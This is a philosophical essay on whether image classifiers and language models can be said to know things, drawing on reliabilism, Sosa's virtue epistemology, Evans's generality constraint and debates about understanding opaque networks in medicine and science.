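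Horsey's more useful point is that chicken sexers are not special. We all recognise chairs and tigers quickly and accurately without being able to say how. If this ruled out knowledge, the trainer would not know that her photographs show cats. A person who can't name any features may also still be using them. In experiments Horsey cites, people had to say whether a written word named a flower, and they often accepted "rows", which sounds like "rose". They evidently converted the letters to sounds, though readers generally feel that they recognise whole words at a glance.

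### The clairvoyant and the man with a thermometer in his head

In 1980 Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance or his own possession of it. One day Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, but no image or feeling accompanies the belief. BonJour thought the belief was unjustified even though a reliable process produced it.

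Lehrer's example, which *Mr. True-Temp* (2006) reprints, is closer to a machine. A surgeon implants a very accurate thermometer in the head of a Mr Truetemp, along with a computer that makes him think of the temperature the thermometer records. He knows nothing about the device and never checks these thoughts, but they are always correct. Lehrer concluded that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature. If Lehrer is right, a network's record of correct answers may not amount to knowledge either.

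One reliabilist reply is that people judge a belief by comparing its source with mental lists of reliable and unreliable processes, and clairvoyance resembles things on most people's unreliable list. This explains why we distrust Norman's belief even when we are told that his power works. It would also mean that our verdict on a network depends partly on what we are used to.

Lyons replies that a belief formed without inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning and inborn constraints, and whose reasoning the person can't observe. Eyesight qualifies, but a device a surgeon has just installed does not. A convolutional network is more like eyesight, because it learned from examples within constraints its designer built in, and it has no access to the steps behind its answers. But Lyons was describing what justifies a belief, so someone would still have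 to show that the network has beliefs.

Goldman suggested that Norman's belief starts out justified but that something else defeats it. For example, if you see a red vase and a friend tells you that it is a white vase under a red light, you are no longer justified in believing it is red. A sensible adult in Norman's place has plenty of general reasons to doubt sudden convictions about the President. A network trained only on photographs has no such background information to ignore, so it is equally hard to call the network irresponsible or responsible.

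In *Internalism and Irrationality*, Wallis argues that BonJour's examples wrongly assume we can easily separate how things seem to a person from the psychological processes that produce his beliefs. The examples do leave a lot out. A real Truetemp would presumably notice within a week that his odd thoughts matched the weather forecast, and would then have a reason to trust them.

Other philosophers accept the examples and require evidence as well as reliability. Juan Comesaña holds that a justified belief must rest on some evidence, and that forming that belief on that evidence must be reliable. Norman has no evidence, so his belief is not justified. In a recent survey of reliabilism, Beddor pays particular attention to views that combine the two requirements and considers them a promising response to the theory's problems. It is unclear whether the network meets the evidence requirement.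 It always bases its answer on the pixels, but Comesaña takes evidence to consist of mental states, and whether the network has any is part of what we are trying to find out.

### Two grades of knowledge

The philosopher Ernest Sosa holds that knowledge comes in more than one grade. He compares a belief to an archer's shot. If a gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and a second gust blows it back, it hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill. Sosa calls a belief apt when it is correct because of the believer's skill, and apt belief is what he calls animal knowledge. Reflective knowledge also requires an apt belief that the first belief is apt, so the person has to be good at judging when she can trust herself.

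A trainer who labels clear photographs of cats has both grades of knowledge. She recognises the cats, and she knows she is good at it and should be more careful with a blurred picture. If the chicken sexers had really known nothing about their own success, they would have had only animal knowledge.

A network is at best a candidate for animal knowledge. It produces a confidence score, but the score can be badly wrong, as it was when a network classified an altered image of a panda as a gibbon. A designer could train a second network to predict the first one's mistakes, and it might do this reliably enough to give users useful warnings. But if we doubt that the first network's score of 0.97 for "cat" is a belief, we have the same reason to doubt that the second network's output is a belief about that belief.

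In the retina case, the network has one part of reflective knowledge and the eye doctor who trained it has the other. The network can tell men's eyes from women's, which the doctor can't do, but it has no information about its own test results. She has those results, so she can have well-founded confidence in the network's ability without sharing it. This raises the possibility that the network is just her instrument.

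### Thermometers and books

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong used a thermometer as a model of knowledge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, a belief that we don't infer from other beliefs is knowledge if it has properties that guarantee its truth through the laws of nature, much as a good thermometer's reading guarantees the temperature. An obvious objection is that even a reliable thermometer doesn't know the temperature, and only the person who reads it does. A book about cats also contains a lot of information, but we would say that its author and readers know about cats, not the book itself.

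A network's ability to classify pictures nobody has labelled does not show that it knows anything. It does distinguish the network from a book, which holds only what its author wrote, but a thermometer also measures temperatures its maker never took. The ability of some networks to answer in words does not show knowledge either. A thermometer with a loudspeaker that announced the temperature when asked would be no closer to knowing it.

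One difference between a knower and an instrument is that a knower can use the same belief in many ways. A woman who believes there is a cat in the kitchen may put away the fish, warn an allergic guest, or stop looking for the cat in the garden, depending on what she wants and what else she believes. A classifier's "cat" score leads to one result, such as a label on a photograph, and anything further depends on the people or programs that use the label.

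General models such as GPT-5.4 do better on this test, because they can name the cat and then answer questions about fish and allergies. But a system could produce all these answers from separate tables, without anything that corresponds to a single belief. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it, a narrower notion than Polanyi's. For Davies, roughly, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a single inner state causes all the steps that conform to the rule.

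Suppose two programs give the correct meanings of fifty words that begin with "un-", such as "unkind" and "unripe". One stores each word separately, and the other uses a single state that reverses the meaning of whatever follows. If we damage one entry in the first program, it gets one word wrong, but if we damage the single state in the second, it gets all fifty wrong. Researchers can run this kind of test on real networks, so whether a network has tacit knowledge in Davies's sense doesn't depend on how clever its answers sound.

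Someone who knows a category also responds to signs of error. A person who has mistaken a stuffed toy for a cat will change her mind when she sees the tag on its paw, and may look more carefully next time. A network changes in response to its mistakes during training, but only because a training program compares its output with a label. Its makers usually stop changing the weights after training, so a classifier will give the same wrong answer every time it is shown the same photograph. A model that also takes text can change its answer when a user points out the tag, although its weights stay the same.

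### Having the concept of a cat

Someone who believes that an animal is a cat needs a concept of a cat, and being able to sort cats from dogs may not be enough to have one. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a test now known as the generality constraint. If a person can think that Felix is hungry and that Rex is asleep, she must also be able to think that Felix is asleep and that Rex is hungry. Her concepts must combine freely with others, at least where the combination makes sense.

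A network that outputs 1,000 category scores may have one for "tabby", but it has no way to combine it with "not", "yesterday" or "belongs to my neighbour". Adding outputs doesn't necessarily solve this. If a network also had scores for "cat", "dog" and "chasing", a picture of a cat chasing a dog and a picture of a dog chasing a cat would both score 1 on all three, so the outputs couldn't show which animal was chasing the other.

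A language model can write both sentences and answer different questions about each. This is evidence that it meets the constraint, but it may have only learned which words go together, without combining concepts. Evans's test may also be too strict. A baby or a pigeon that recognises cats probably can't recombine its concepts freely, yet some philosophers would say it has a simple concept of a cat rather than none.

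López-Rubio adopts an undemanding notion of this kind in *Throwing light on black boxes*. He discusses networks trained to recognise scenes such as dining rooms and airports. Some of their units came to respond to chairs or tables, although the labels didn't include furniture. Some networks that generate pictures of scenes also had units for objects. When researchers switched on such a unit at a chosen place in the picture, the object appeared and its surroundings changed to match, so that a new window might be reflected in other things in the room. Switching on the unit for doors in the middle of the sky often produced nothing.

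López-Rubio concludes that these categories already exist in the pictures and don't depend on human knowledge or language. The evidence supports the claim that nobody taught the networks what a chair is. It is weaker support for his broader conclusion, because people built the rooms, put chairs in them, photographed them and sorted the photographs by type of room. He also distinguishes visual categories, which a network can learn, from concepts, which belong to human thought, and says that only a person can connect the two.

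### Abstraction without magic

Buckner, who argued that some of a network's features may be artefacts, has made a larger claim about what networks do when they learn a category. Empiricist philosophers such as John Locke held that our ideas come from experience, so they had to explain how a child who has seen only particular triangles gets a general idea of a triangle. They credited the mind with a faculty of abstraction, which their critics found mysterious. George Berkeley said he could not form the idea of a triangle with no particular shape.

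In a University of Houston account of his work, Buckner says that deep convolutional networks help us understand "for the first time" how this faculty works. A chair looks very different from the front than from above, and a category like "chair" has to cover both views. Engineers use the term "nuisance variation" for differences in position, size or angle that don't affect the category, and Buckner argues that a network's layers gradually remove it.

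One way many convolutional networks do this is by keeping only the largest of several neighbouring outputs. Suppose a filter that detects the edge of a chair leg gives the outputs 0, 0.9, 0 and 0 at four neighbouring positions. If the chair moves slightly, the outputs become 0, 0, 0.9 and 0, but the largest is still 0.9. The next layer therefore receives a signal that there is a chair leg in this area, without its exact position. It can combine this with similar signals for a seat and a backrest, and a later neuron can respond to either a front view or a side view. After many such steps, very different pictures of chairs produce similar outputs. On this account, a general idea of a chair doesn't have to be a picture of a chair with no particular shape, so Berkeley's objection no longer applies.

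Empiricism may not deserve all the credit, because the designer built in the repeated filters and the rule of keeping the largest output. A philosopher who believes in inborn ideas could cite this as support. An empiricist can answer that a built-in way of processing pictures is not a built-in idea of a chair, and that Locke never denied that the mind has inborn abilities.

Experiments on texture raise a more serious difficulty. A network that classifies a leopard-print sofa as a leopard has ignored many differences between pictures, but not the right ones, because it abstracted the leopard's coat. Buckner's account can explain how a network forms a general category from particular examples, but we still have to test each network to find out which category it has formed.

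### Skill and consciousness

Perhaps the network has a different sort of knowledge. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle, from knowing that something is the case. If recognising cats is a skill, a network might know how to do it without having any beliefs about cats.

This doesn't answer the comparison with instruments, because Ryle didn't count every reliable performance as skill. He pointed out that a clock keeps good time and a circus seal performs its tricks perfectly, yet we don't call them intelligent. A skilled person, he thought, pays attention to what she is doing, corrects herself and adapts to new conditions. Unlike a clock, a network has adapted during training and can handle new pictures, but it doesn't try to do better. Other philosophers reject Ryle's distinction between knowing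 how and knowing that. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing that a particular way is a way to ride one. If they are right, know-how requires belief.

Another view is that only a conscious subject can know anything. Blindsight lends it some support. Some people with damage to the visual parts of the brain say they see nothing in part of their field of vision, yet when asked to guess where a light is in that area, they are right far more often than chance. Many of us would hesitate to say they know where the light is. But a woman in dreamless sleep still knows her own address, so knowledge doesn't require awareness at the time. A defender of the view can reply that she could become aware of her address by waking up, while a network presumably can't become aware of anything.

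Recent writers disagree about how much consciousness matters to knowledge. *Epistemology in the age of large language models* asks whether knowledge can exist without a conscious observer. It finds no definitive answer but credits language models with a form of knowledge that may not qualify as justified true belief. *The Epistemological AI Turn* (2026) is more doubtful. Such models produce organised information that we would readily call knowledge in a person, and the paper asks what justifies using the word for models if we also think they lack the human capacity for knowledge. It concludes that no clear argument settles the question and that "we simply do not yet know."

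Part of the disagreement is about what "know" means. A philosopher who thinks reliably giving true answers is enough for knowledge and one who requires a conscious believer can agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about whether it knows anything. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) worked out what each of the standard philosophical definitions would mean for a language model, and found gaps and inconsistencies in how language model researchers use the term.

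### What a person gains from an opaque network

The eye doctor can learn from her network without settling any of this. We gain knowledge from thermometers without crediting them with beliefs, and she can learn a patient's sex from the network's output in the same way, provided the network is reliable for patients like hers. Sanford Goldberg argues that what we learn from other people depends partly on how reliable they are. If an informant's belief falls just short of being justified, so does the listener's, however careful the listener is. The same reasoning suggests that a doctor can't turn an unreliable output into knowledge by reading it carefully.

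She also needs evidence of reliability from outside the network. Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who trusts her fuel gauge without having any reason to. Whenever it reads "full," she takes the tank to be full and counts the reading as correct, so she concludes that the gauge has a perfect record. A doctor who marked a network's answers against its own predictions would likewise find it right 100% of the time. Her check would give her no evidence of reliability because it could not have revealed an error, whereas a comparison with the hospital files could have.

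The Greek word behind "epistemology" can be translated as "knowledge", "understanding" or "acquaintance", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology* (2005), but understanding goes further than knowing. The doctor may know that a retina belongs to a man without understanding what makes it different from a woman's.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that our understanding is limited by a lack of evidence linking a network to the real world, rather than by the network's opacity. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty. She compares networks with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. In the model, even mild preferences can leave the groups living in separate areas. We can learn from it without knowing how a programmer wrote the code, but we need evidence that real people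 choose their homes in a similar way. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) sets out Sullivan's argument and the replies to it.

The comparison is less convincing than it first looks. Anyone who hears Schelling's rule understands why the groups separate, and only the details of the code remain hidden, whereas with an image network the rule itself is hidden. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart make a similar distinction in their reply, accepting that people can gain a weak sort of understanding from a network they don't understand, but not an explanation of why things happen. Boge and Mosig illustrate this with the protein program AlphaFold2. Biologists have learned a great deal about the shapes of proteins from it, and an enormous amount of evidence connects it with real proteins, but it still doesn't explain why a protein folds as it does.

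Boge and Mosig nevertheless think that Räz and Beisbart ask too much in requiring an understanding of how the whole network works. It may be enough to find out what the network has learned. Particle physicists did this with a network that picked out signs of interesting events in their data. Giving it extra quantities calculated from the laws of physics hardly improved its performance, which suggested that it had already extracted that information from the data. When the physicists removed the same kind of information from the data, performance collapsed. They learned what the network was using without examining its weights. Delavari and colleagues partly did this with retinas, but they tested their 14 hypotheses on eyes and not on the network.

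Boge and Mosig want researchers to test such explanations as strictly as any others in science. The history of scurvy shows why an explanation is useful. In the eighteenth century the naval surgeon James Lind demonstrated that lemons cured the disease, and the British navy later gave its sailors a daily ration. For more than a century the cure sometimes failed, and nobody knew why. The navy had boiled the juice to preserve it, stored it in copper, or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. Researchers could explain the failures only after they identified vitamin C in the 1930s. A hospital with an accurate but unexplained network is in a similar position to the navy. If it buys a new camera or starts to treat different patients, it can't tell in advance whether the change will make the network fail.
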